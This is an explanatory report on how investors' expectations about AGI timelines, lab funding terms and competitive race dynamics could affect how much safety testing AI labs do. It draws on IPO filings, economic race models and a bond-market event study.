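# How Investor Beliefs About AGI Timelines Shape Safety Incentives at AI Labs

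## Who funds AI labs and how their expectations could reach safety decisions

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet; and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Building these models costs far more than most labs have earned so far, so they raise money from outside. Many of their investors hope for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. Labs also spend time and money on safety, the work of keeping their models from doing serious harm. A common worry is that investors who expect AGI soon push labs to spend less of both on safety. But labs would have reasons to hurry even if their investors had no interest in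 AGI, and it is hard to separate the effect of those reasons from the investors' influence.

### What the words mean

People often define AGI differently. OpenAI means AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (September 2026). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) for the research organization RAND, collects eight definitions, one of which requires social change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. It also separates three dates that a single forecast can confuse: when a lab first has such a system, when businesses use it widely, and when the economy measurably changes. The gaps between them can be long. American factories, for example, took two to four decades to turn electricity into productivity gains. Investors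 have most reason to care about the date of wide use, because customers pay for AI when they use it.

An AGI timeline is a person's or a market's expectation of when AGI will arrive. It is best stated as probabilities by date, since "2033" alone could mean near-certainty or a 50% chance. A company's valuation is the total value of its shares at the price of the most recently issued ones. Investors usually quote it "post-money," which includes the newly raised cash. Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026 at $380 billion post-money, according to the investors' guide *Anthropic IPO Preview*, so the buyers got about 8% of the company. Safety work means research, testing, monitoring and staffing meant to keep models from causing serious harm, rather than to make them more capable. A lab's safety incentive is what it gains or loses, in money, control or standing, by doing more or less of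 that work.

Lab leaders give the earliest dates for AGI. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues found some of them placing it one to four years away. That January, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, predicted that models would match Nobel laureates in several fields within one to two years. Axios reported that by September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leaders and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia were openly invoking AGI's arrival. Independent forecasters gave later dates. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the median was about 2033 in early 2026, down from about 2070 in 2020, and a 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a median of 2047. These forecasts aren't directly comparable. Metaculus sets a lower bar for AGI than many definitions do, so its users would probably give a later date for a stricter version. The survey predates three years of fast progress, and the same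 researchers might well give an earlier year now.

### Who the investors are

Venture funds buy stakes in young companies, and growth funds invest larger sums later. The investment firm ICONIQ led a $13 billion round for Anthropic in September 2025. GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, and the investment firm Coatue led the February round. Funds like these profit mostly by selling their shares for more than they paid. A fund manager can therefore invest as if AGI will arrive soon without believing it, as long as the next buyer will also invest on that basis.

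Some investors are also suppliers, so the lab pays them too. Amazon and Google rent computing power to Anthropic, resell its models for a fee and compete with it using their own models. After Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO) in November 2026, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Together they had invested roughly $51 billion. Anthropic, in turn, has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic says its cloud partners "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors."

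Seven chip and cloud companies bought $26 billion of Anthropic shares in a private sale alongside the IPO. Google and Nvidia took $10 billion each, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026), and Microsoft, AMD, Broadcom, Micron and TSMC's investment arm took the rest. A supplier that owns shares in a lab gains from the lab's growth through both the shares and the lab's orders, and the orders bring in revenue even if AGI never comes. The Anthropic shares carry no vote on ordinary matters, so any influence these suppliers have must come through contracts, prices and the lab's need for chips.

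Public shareholders began funding AI labs in 2026. SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that the public had bought 1.127 billion of its shares at $83 each. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June but was still private in early December. In an interview quoted in AsiaOne's *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026), its finance chief, Sarah Friar, explained the decision to go public by saying that public markets are "much bigger than the private markets." A venture fund may wait years for a chance to sell, while a public shareholder who changes their mind about AGI can sell the same day.

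Then there are the people inside. Labs pay staff partly in shares, which gives a safety researcher and a salesperson the same stake in the price. At Anthropic the seven co-founders hold about 240 million shares each, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, or nearly $20 billion apiece at the offer price, most of which they have promised to give away. Employees also get a separate class of share that carries votes on a few limited matters and no claim on profits, as set out in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). (An S-1 is the document a company files with the US securities regulator before first selling shares to the public.)

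### Why the money has to come first

Labs have to commit to computing power, or "compute," long before they know how much they will need, because the companies that build the data centers and order the chips want a signed contract first. A lab also pays to train a model before anybody can buy it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on compute and infrastructure for developing future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent on serving its customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

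Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80% of its revenue in that half-year came from businesses that pay by use, and many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic told investors that it "must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, by the final IPO documents, these commitments came to roughly $900 billion over many years, with about $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September. The company took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter. Four quarters at that rate would bring in $67 billion, which is less than the commitments due in those twelve months, even before salaries.

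Anthropic could get through the next year without raising money from investors. It lost more than $8 billion on its operations in 2025, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. But the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that it had $131 billion on hand even before the IPO and that more cash came in than went out in the first half of 2026. Still, Anthropic couldn't go several years without growing, because its commitments keep coming due. OpenAI looked more exposed in June, when it was still spending more than it earned and an analyst quoted by AsiaOne saw few other places where it could find enough capital.

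### From a belief to a safety decision

Investors' expectations could change how much safety work a lab does without any investor ever mentioning safety. The proposed chain starts with the price and terms of funding. Investors who expect AGI in three years should pay more for a share in a lab, or lend it more at lower interest, than investors who expect AGI in 2047. They should also care more about where the lab stands in three years. Some funding terms do seem to depend on fast growth. Broadcom has offered up to $42 billion in loans to cover Anthropic's chip rent, and the 9% interest accumulates instead of falling due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). But a lender could accept those terms because it expects AGI or just because it expects a very good software business, and the terms alone don't show which.

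Funding terms can also set what a lab must deliver and when. If a lab receives part of its money only after reaching a milestone, the planned date for that milestone becomes a deadline. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock as Anthropic received and deployed its chips, Amazon offered up to $20 billion more on milestones, and Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. None of these terms sets a deadline for releasing a model, but if new models bring in most of the new revenue, a revenue deadline is in practice a release deadline. Investors' growth expectations create a weaker form of pressure. When investors have paid a share price that assumes fast growth, a slow year means a lower price in the next funding round, which reduces the value of everyone's shares, including those held by staff.

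The strength of this link in practice is unclear. Zinner points out that a supplier's contractual rights are not evidence that it has used them to pressure Anthropic. The IPO also weakened some of those rights, because Google and AMD paid in $12.5 billion that Anthropic would otherwise have had to draw later, under conditions.

Investors' deadlines can lead a lab to cut back on testing, safety staff and openness. The lab may spend less time testing, restricting or holding back a model before offering it widely (its release pacing), because each extra week of testing is a week without sales from that model. It may give fewer resources to safety researchers, who need some of the same scarce compute as the people building the next model. It may also delay publishing a dangerous test result, which could put off customers.

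Investors' belief that AGI is coming soon could also make labs more careful. A lab with $131 billion in the bank can afford to hire safety researchers, and investors who expect AGI soon have a great deal to lose if the lab causes a disaster first. So even if investors' beliefs do reach safety decisions, their optimism doesn't necessarily make labs less careful.

### Other reasons to hurry

Ordinary product competition might explain most of the haste. Customers who can leave at short notice will leave for a better model, and Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to models that had fallen behind rivals' in practical quality. By his reading of the S-1, Anthropic won't slow down unless the whole industry does, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't get AI to improve AI. A lab funded by a very rich charity instead of investors would face the same customers and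 rivals.

National rivalry also discourages pausing. In September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said of pausing AI, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Officials who think this way are unlikely to make labs wait, and lab leaders may agree with them.

Founders' beliefs also matter. Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, named "a personal AGI" for everyone on Earth as one of the company's three goals, and Anthropic's founders hold just over half of the general shareholder vote. People who think AGI is close, and that they will handle it better than the next lab, would hurry even if they were spending their own money. Some insiders say they want to go slower. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved the safety problems well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. If they mean it and their labs race anyway, something besides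 their own wishes is driving the pace. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, doubts that tech companies' actions match their messaging, and pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

Labs may also shape investors' beliefs about timelines, since a lab that needs money has a reason to announce a short one. Sarma and colleagues observe that the firms that invest the most often make the boldest claims about AGI, so the spending and the claims reinforce each other. They add that firms may spend because they fear a rival will reach AGI first, or because they see few other attractive investments. Heavy spending is therefore weak evidence that anyone has concluded AGI is near.

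Researchers can separate these explanations by looking for times when only one of the causes changes. If investors lose faith in AGI while rivals' products stay the same, and labs then change how long they test, investors probably influenced the decision. Comparing labs also helps. Google DeepMind can draw on Alphabet's profits, while OpenAI depends on raising new capital, so if both rush equally, the need for outside money is probably not the main cause. This comparison is imperfect because Alphabet's shareholders also have opinions about AI.

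If competition drives a lab's release dates, they should follow rivals' releases however its fundraising is going. If rivalry with China drives them, American labs should speed up together after news from China, including the labs that need no money. If founders' convictions drive them, the schedule should hardly change between good markets and bad ones. If labs shorten their AGI timelines to raise money, their shortest timelines should appear just before funding rounds, and the dates they give on stage should be earlier than those in securities filings, where a false statement can bring a lawsuit.

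The best evidence that investors' expectations affect safety decisions would be a document, such as a contract that ties funding to a model's release date or board minutes in which an investor objects to a delay. The strongest evidence against this would be a case in which a lab held back a finished model for more testing while raising money, and still raised it.

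## What economic models predict about capital, speed and safety

Economists have modelled races for new technologies since the 1970s, often as contests for a patent. Their models of AI labs add a danger that grows as the labs move faster. These models can show which investor beliefs should matter and in which direction, but not what investors have done to a particular lab. Depending on the assumptions, more money makes labs either more careful or more reckless.

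### One more month of testing

Suppose a lab has finished a model and must decide whether to test it for another month. The extra month would reduce by two percentage points the chance of an incident that destroys the company. But a rival might reach a valuable goal, such as AGI, first during that month. The preemption risk is the chance of this happening per month of delay.

Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion and the prize for reaching AGI first is also worth $100 billion. An extra month of safety testing lowers the owners' risk of losing the lab's full value by two percentage points, which saves them $2 billion on average. If the delay lowers the lab's chance of winning by one point, it costs them $1 billion on average, so testing is worth the money. If AGI seems near and the delay lowers that chance by five points, it costs them $5 billion, and testing is no longer worth the money.

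A higher valuation alone shouldn't make a lab hurry if the prize rises in proportion. If the lab and the prize were each worth $900 billion, testing would save $18 billion and the delay would cost $9 billion or $45 billion, so the lab would make the same two choices. Testing is worthwhile when the cut in disaster risk times the lab's worth exceeds the preemption risk times the prize. Scaling the lab's worth and the prize equally doesn't change which product is larger, so the choice depends on the preemption risk.

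But the prize may well be worth more than the lab. People who expect AGI soon often think it will be worth far more than any AI business today.

| Lab worth $100 billion | Prize | Preemption risk per month | Saved by testing | Cost of delay | Does testing pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI seems distant | $100 billion | 1 point | $2 billion | $1 billion | Yes |
| AGI seems near | $100 billion | 5 points | $2 billion | $5 billion | No |
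| AGI seems distant, but the prize is larger | $300 billion | 1 point | $2 billion | $3 billion | No |

A lab's valuation already includes its chance of winning the prize, so its incentive to test depends on how much of the valuation comes from that chance. Suppose two labs are each worth $300 billion and have a one-in-three chance of winning. The established lab has a business worth $240 billion and is competing for a $180 billion prize, while the speculative lab has a business worth $30 billion and is competing for an $810 billion prize. The extra month of testing saves either lab's owners $6 billion. If the delay raises the risk of preemption by one percentage point, it costs the established lab $1.8 billion and the speculative lab $8.1 billion, so only the established lab keeps testing.

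The figures so far include only the owners' losses. If the incident would also do $900 billion of damage to everyone else, the month of testing saves $20 billion in total. The delay costs society much less than it costs the lab, because if a rival wins, its owners get the prize. So testing can be worthwhile for society even when it loses the lab money.

Courts can make a lab pay for the harm it does, but only up to what it owns, so investors' money at least gives a lab something to lose in court. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, judged that a sudden $20 billion liability would probably bankrupt several AI startups, though possibly not Anthropic, which might be able to raise more money. Anthropic had more than $120 billion on hand before its IPO.

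### What a lab has to lose

Banking research predicts that firms are more careful when they have more to lose, which runs against the usual worry about investors. In 1990 the economist Michael Keeley proposed that American banks had begun to take more risk because of growing competition. When regulation limited competition, a bank's license to operate was valuable, and a bank that failed lost it. Competition made the license less valuable, so banks had less reason to be careful, and because the government insured deposits, savers had little reason to leave a bank that took risks. Keeley found that banks with more market power held more capital relative to their assets and paid lower interest on large uninsured deposits, which suggests that lenders thought them safer.

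A firm's franchise value is the value of its existing business, which it would lose in a disaster. In the testing example, a higher franchise value raises the lab's worth but does not change the prize. Suppose the lab with a $300 billion prize and one point of preemption risk is worth $400 billion instead of $100 billion. An extra month of testing now saves $8 billion and costs $3 billion, so the extra testing is worthwhile again. A lab should therefore become more careful when investors bid up its value because of the revenue it already earns.

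Trout discusses a related model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which owners care about the future profits they would lose in a bankruptcy. A firm that mainly fears ruin by accident may take more care than is good for society, while a firm that mainly fears running out of money takes too little, because spending on safety brings bankruptcy closer. Trout cites some evidence for this from outside AI, including a study of airlines, in which firms with thin operating margins had less safe products or more workplace injuries. On this view, a lab that raises a great deal of money would test more than a lab that is running out of it.

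The comparison with banks is weaker when investors expect AGI soon. A bank license is valuable because the bank can expect to use it for decades. An investor who expects AGI in three years may think that a lab that comes second will have an obsolete product and few customers. To that investor, much of the lab's existing business is worth little unless the lab wins. A short timeline can therefore reduce franchise value while raising the prize and the preemption risk, and all three changes make testing less attractive.

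### More money per lab, or more labs

The testing example takes the preemption risk as given, but that risk depends on what rivals do. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early model of this in 2016, and *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between zero and one. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's level of safety. "Enmity" measures how bad a team thinks it would be to lose to another team, from zero, where it doesn't mind who wins, to one, where losing is as bad as a disaster.

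Suppose the leading team is 0.2 ahead in capability and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, the follower can win only by choosing a level below 0.2, which would give it a payoff of just under 0.2. Letting the leader win gives it half of 0.4, which is 0.2, so it has no reason to undercut. If the leader were any safer, the follower would cut its own safety and win. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is therefore its lead divided by enmity, here 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to one, the leader's safety falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. An investor who believes the runner-up's shares will be worthless adds something like enmity to the race, even if the labs' founders are friends.

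Money plays no role in Armstrong and colleagues' model because a team's capability never changes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) includes it by having each firm split limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it causes "doom," the paper's word for an existential catastrophe. The first firm to reach AGI wins an enormous prize, but doom hurts every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

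When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more firms, the firms together put more of it into speed, and AGI is more likely to bring doom when it comes. Above a critical number of firms, each keeps racing although it expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not the paper's, that the prize is worth 100, every firm loses 200 if doom occurs, and the chance of doom is 10%. Each of two equal firms then expects 45 from the prize and loses 20 to the risk of doom, for a total of 25. With four firms the total is 2.5, and with five it is minus 2. But if one of the five quits while the others carry on, it still bears the risk of doom and has no chance at the prize, so its total falls to minus 20. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the three economists, told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's policy school, that firms in this position "may as well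 participate and hope to be the one that wins." The example holds the chance of doom at 10%, but in the model that chance rises with the number of firms, so the total turns negative with fewer firms.

Extra resources for every firm always bring AGI sooner. Below the critical number, they also lower the risk of doom when AGI arrives, and above it they raise that risk. One way this can happen is in a simplified race where the risk depends on how a firm divides its budget, not on the budget's size. At any moment, a firm compares winning now with staying in a race that somebody will win later. With the numbers above, winning now is worth 70 (a 90% chance of 100, minus the 20 the firm expects to lose to doom).

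With two firms, the end of the race is worth 25 to each on average, but a firm might value it at only 15 today because it lies in the future. Extra money for every firm brings the end closer and might raise that value to 20. The advantage of winning now over continuing to race then falls from 55 to 50, so each firm has less reason to trade safety for speed. With eight firms, the end is worth about minus 9 to each, and bringing it closer might lower its value today from minus 5 to minus 7. The advantage of winning now then grows from 75 to 77, and the firms move resources from safety to speed.

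If this is right, it matters whether investors who expect AGI soon give more money to existing labs or fund new ones, because new labs make the race more dangerous, while money for a few existing labs can make it safer. Dziuda suggested to UChicago Harris that governments might limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain. It is hard to tell whether the industry is above or below the critical number, because the answer depends on the chance of doom and on how much each lab would lose by it. There may also be a natural limit on the number of labs. *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2018 paper, models a winner-takes-all race in which only the most competitive teams choose to spend on research, so the field stays small. Cheap capital could weaken that limit by letting more teams afford to enter.

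Mattias Polborn, one of Dziuda's co-authors, reached a nearly opposite result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025). In his model, each player decides how much to restrain its technology, and the least restrained player determines the chance of catastrophe for all. If no catastrophe occurs, every player has a product, and less restrained products are more likely to win the market. The danger is greatest with two competitors, at least when the prize is small compared with the catastrophe. With more competitors, a slightly less restrained product is less likely to change who wins, so players gain less by reducing restraint. All the players end up equally reckless, at a level that depends only on the one that values winning most. A single lab whose investors care only about first place could therefore lower the standard for everyone.

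The two models disagree mainly because they assume different kinds of competition. Polborn's 2025 model fits better if labs divide a market among products that all exist, and the 2026 model fits better if the first lab to reach AGI takes most of the value. It isn't clear which is right for AI. A separate report from RAND uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a lead that grows because better AI brings wider use, which funds still better AI, until rivals can't catch up. Without that feedback, an early lead in AGI is temporary, and being first is worth much less than many investors suppose.

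### Whether a bigger danger slows the race

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) argues that the prospect of a catastrophe, however severe, may not deter competitors from risking it if everyone would share the harm. The paper uses an option game, a model in which players hold the right to make an irreversible investment and choose when to use it. The two players are countries, with the United States and China in mind, but the logic also applies to companies.

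Suppose that deploying AGI costs 10 and has an 80% chance of being safe, that each player loses 100 in a catastrophe, and that the first to deploy safely gets the whole prize. The player who deploys expects 80% of the prize, minus 10 for the investment and 20 for the possible catastrophe. A player who waits while the other deploys gets no prize and also expects to lose 20. Since the expected loss from catastrophe is the same either way, deploying is better than waiting whenever the prize exceeds 12.5. But the deploying player expects a net gain only if the prize exceeds 37.5, and the two players together only if it exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range in which players deploy at an expected loss, here from 12.5 to 37.5, the "suicide region." If the loss from a catastrophe doubles, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper limit rises to 62.5, so the greater danger widens the region without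 deterring deployment.

The result is worse if a player thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it gives the rival only a 60% chance of deploying safely, beating the rival prevents an expected loss of 20, which is more than the cost of deploying, so the player would deploy even if the prize were worth nothing. Tan calls this the "saviour premium." Founders who trust only themselves with AGI are in this position.

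Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. In the original example, if the loser received 40% of the prize, nobody would deploy until the prize was worth 62.5, the point at which the two players together gain from deployment. Some investors already share the prize this way. Google, for instance, runs its own lab and owns part of Anthropic, so it doesn't lose everything if Anthropic wins. Investors who own stakes in several labs should care less about which is first, although they may have little say in how any of them is run.

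Tan's argument assumes that if one player waits, the other deploys at once and just as dangerously. If the other might wait too, the size of the catastrophe matters again. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop at every moment and can respond to each other. Safety knowledge advances at its own steady speed. When the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome. If it is high, racing is no longer stable, and the firms can slow to the speed of safety knowledge. In between, both outcomes are stable, so what happens depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

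I think this describes companies that watch each other closely better than a single choice between deploying and waiting does, but it depends on the firms being able to see each other.

Fudenberg and Koh show that restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its newest models for a while, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues had found that danger instead rises as teams learn more about each other's abilities. Teams in their model choose how safe to be once and can't react afterwards, so a team that learns its rival is close can only cut corners. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a firm that sees its rival speed up can respond, and the prospect of that response keeps both slow.

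Investors' patience affects how a firm plays this game. A firm that discounts future profits less has more to lose from a disaster, so it has more reason to show restraint. A lab whose investors want their money back quickly should therefore be harder to keep at a safe pace.

### What a month of delay has to be worth

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assigns numbers to a race much like the one in the testing example. Three labs each have their own business and compete for a prize worth three times as much as one lab's business. A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three. As in the testing example, only the ratio of the prize to the business matters, so doubling both changes nothing.

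Gan assumes that a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5. If three labs are level, a month's delay therefore lowers a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points, which is between the two cases in the testing example. Because the prize is large compared with the lab's total worth, that loss equals 2.5% of its worth. Getting its money a month later costs it another 0.25%. So a lab will accept the delay only if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about 2.75 points. But one lab's delay makes only its own third of the industry's work safer, so a month's delay by all three would have to cut the total risk by about 8.3 points before any of them would choose to delay alone. If a common rule delayed all three, none would lose ground to the others, and a cut of 0.25 points would be enough.

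In Gan's main scenario, labs race from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Competing labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, with a 6% chance.

These figures illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that labs would put half their compute into research. The contest for the prize explains 91% of the extra catastrophe risk if Gan removes the contest from the model first, but only 39% if Gan first makes each lab count the full danger of its own work and then removes the contest.

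Gan's formula also shows how the cost of capital could matter. The main scenario uses a discount rate of 3% a year, which is low for investors in risky companies. At 20% a year, the cost of getting the money a month later rises from 0.25% to about 1.7%, and the required cut in total risk rises from 8.3 to 12.5 points. When the required cut is that large, labs in the model put every chip they can into research. Investors who demand high returns could therefore speed up a race even if they had no opinion about AGI.

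The models also differ on whether one lab can slow the others by slowing down first. UChicago Harris reports that in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, rivals should respond to a believable promise of caution by slowing down too. In Gan's model, how rivals respond to a small amount of restraint depends on the prize. With three labs, rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times one lab's business, and speed up if it is worth less.

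### Safety that customers notice

The models so far treat safety as a single quantity, but competition can reward some kinds of safety and neglect others. Trout separates accidents that hurt a company's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Chatbots that invent facts, for example, annoy paying customers and keep banks from using them for important work. A lab that solved this problem would win customers, so competition pushes labs to work on it, and the work is hard to tell apart from ordinary product improvement.

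Customers have little reason to pay for protection against rare catastrophes. They can't tell whether a model is slightly less likely to cause a disaster that has never happened, and most of the victims would be other people. Trout argues that research on such risks gives a lab no reliable advantage, and that startups under pressure to grow quickly will put it off. More competition could therefore make products safer in ordinary use while raising the risk of a catastrophe.

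Trout argues for compulsory insurance against catastrophes and works for an AI insurance company, although the company didn't fund the paper. One study of other industries found that firms in more concentrated ones invested more in pollution control, but later work contradicted it. Some customers, such as large banks, may also have their own reasons to avoid a supplier that might cause a rare disaster.

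### What the models predict

Several of these predictions differ from what people would expect if investors simply made labs careless.

- **The source of a high valuation should matter more than its size.** When a lab's value rises because of current sales, it should test for longer. When its value rises because investors expect AGI soon, it should test for less time.
- **Labs should cut testing when a rival seems close**, even if their own share price hasn't moved.
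- **Labs that are short of cash should cut safety work first.** If rich labs cut it just as much, franchise value is probably not protecting anyone.
- **Money for new labs should do more harm than money for existing ones**, although Polborn's 2025 model predicts the reverse.
- **Work on reliability should grow faster than work on rare catastrophes**, and the gap should widen as competition increases.

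These predictions are hard to check because nobody outside a lab, and perhaps nobody inside it, knows how much a month of testing lowers the chance of disaster. The prize and the preemption risk are also matters of opinion. Two labs with the same valuation could make opposite choices and both be acting sensibly given their beliefs.

The models also treat each lab as a single decision-maker that maximizes its own payoff. In a real lab, the payoff calculation depends on the beliefs of whoever decides when to release an AI model. Investors' beliefs matter if they change that person's mind, lead to that person's replacement, or alter what the lab can afford.

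## What bond markets show about investors' beliefs

Investors rarely publish their beliefs about AGI, and those who do often own shares that would gain from the attention. Economists have therefore tried to infer these beliefs from market prices. Some of the most careful attempts use US government bonds (Treasuries), which have no direct connection to AI.

A Treasury bond is a loan to the US government. If investors pay $67.56 today for a bond that pays $100 in ten years, their money grows by 4% a year, which is the bond's yield. If demand pushes the price up to $68.21, the yield falls to 3.9%, a drop of ten basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). The real interest rate is the rate after inflation. Yields on TIPS, US government bonds whose payments rise with inflation, show the real rate fairly directly.

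### Why growth and extinction should both raise interest rates

People save partly because they expect to need the money more later than they do now. Someone who expects to be fourteen times richer in ten years has little reason to save, and someone who expects humanity to be extinct by then has none. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argued that if investors came to expect either outcome, they would save less and borrow more. Borrowers would then have to offer higher interest to attract the savings that remained. The simplest version of the argument is a standard formula:

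r = ρ + g/σ

In the equation r = ρ + σg, r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of people's spending. The term ρ combines their impatience with the yearly chance that they won't be alive to spend their savings, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady spending from year to year. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Chow and colleagues call AI transformative if it raises growth above 30% a year, which would put the rate above 31% with the same ρ and σ. A 2% chance of extinction each year raises ρ, and therefore the rate, by about two percentage points, even if growth stays the same.

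Rates should respond even if investors think these outcomes are unlikely. Suppose investors see a 10% chance of 30% growth in some future year and a 90% chance of the usual 1%. The same model gives a rate of about 4.3% for that year, more than double the usual 2%.

Uncertainty pushes the other way, because people who fear a bad future save in case it comes. The fuller formula subtracts a term for this:

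r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth, the square of its standard deviation. If σ is 0.5, people care more about keeping their spending steady, and a rise in expected growth from 1% to 2% raises the interest rate from 3% to 5%. But the same news might also leave investors unsure whether AI will make them richer or poorer. If that raises the standard deviation of growth from almost zero to 12 percentage points, the rate falls to about 2.1%, below the original 3%.

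Share prices are a worse gauge of these beliefs than bond yields, because expecting AGI could raise or lower them. Faster growth raises companies' future profits, but a higher interest rate makes those profits worth less today, and a higher chance of extinction also lowers share prices.

Chow and colleagues also found that real interest rates were higher when people expected faster growth. They measured expected inflation using inflation-linked bonds and surveys of forecasters in 89 countries. Many earlier researchers had estimated it from past inflation, which is a poor guide when inflation changes quickly. But nobody in those countries was forecasting growth near 30%, so the prediction about AI goes far beyond the data. In theory, growth would also not raise rates if extra money remained valuable after growth took off, either because people mostly want to keep up with their neighbours or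 because AI keeps creating new things worth buying, though the risk of extinction would still raise them.

Chow and colleagues first published the argument in a 2023 blog post, when real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the market was badly wrong.

MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reported in September that long-term Treasury yields had since risen to multiyear highs. AI can raise yields even if nobody expects AGI, so this may not be the rise that Chow and colleagues predicted. An investor quoted in Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026) put AI-related investment at $750 billion to $850 billion a year, and the big cloud companies are borrowing heavily to pay for it. When companies sell more long-term bonds, every long-term borrower has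 to offer a higher yield to find buyers. De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls (2026) describe several ways this could happen in *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates*. MSCI thinks the effect is limited because the bonds of AI companies are becoming less like Treasuries. Inflation has also affected yields, so their level is weak evidence of what investors believe about AGI.

### What happened around thirty release dates

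An event study avoids part of this problem. Researchers choose dates on which relevant news arrived, measure how prices moved around them, and compare those moves with price moves around other dates. A single date is weak evidence because other news arrives at the same time, but the effects of unrelated news should roughly cancel out over many dates.

Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, applied this method to the release of new AI models. Their July 2026 version covers OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the four labs that most often ranked near the top of Arena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. These labs made 31 major releases on 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025, because GPT-4 and the first Claude came out on the same day.

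Yields fell around the model releases, on average by more than ten basis points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They should have risen if the releases made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Some news may have leaked, since outside experts often see models early. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, had GPT-4.5 a week before the public did. The early start also makes it harder to be sure the release caused the fall.

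Yields move all the time, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance would produce falls this large. They replaced the real release dates with random trading days from the same years, 5,000 times, and counted how often the random dates gave a result as extreme. This test assumes that labs don't time their releases in any pattern, which would be wrong if they hurry to respond to each other's releases. Andrews and Farboodi therefore ran a second test that kept the real dates and shifted the record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. That test needs data from long after each release, so they left out releases after early July 2025.

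They then sorted the releases by how the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of general AI moved around each release date. It moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13. The table gives p-values, corrected for testing many bonds at once. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields. Researchers often treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of a real effect.

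| Releases | Random dates, 15 days either side | Random dates, 30 days either side | Shifted yields, 15 days either side | Shifted yields, 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the AGI forecast moved earlier | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where it moved later | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

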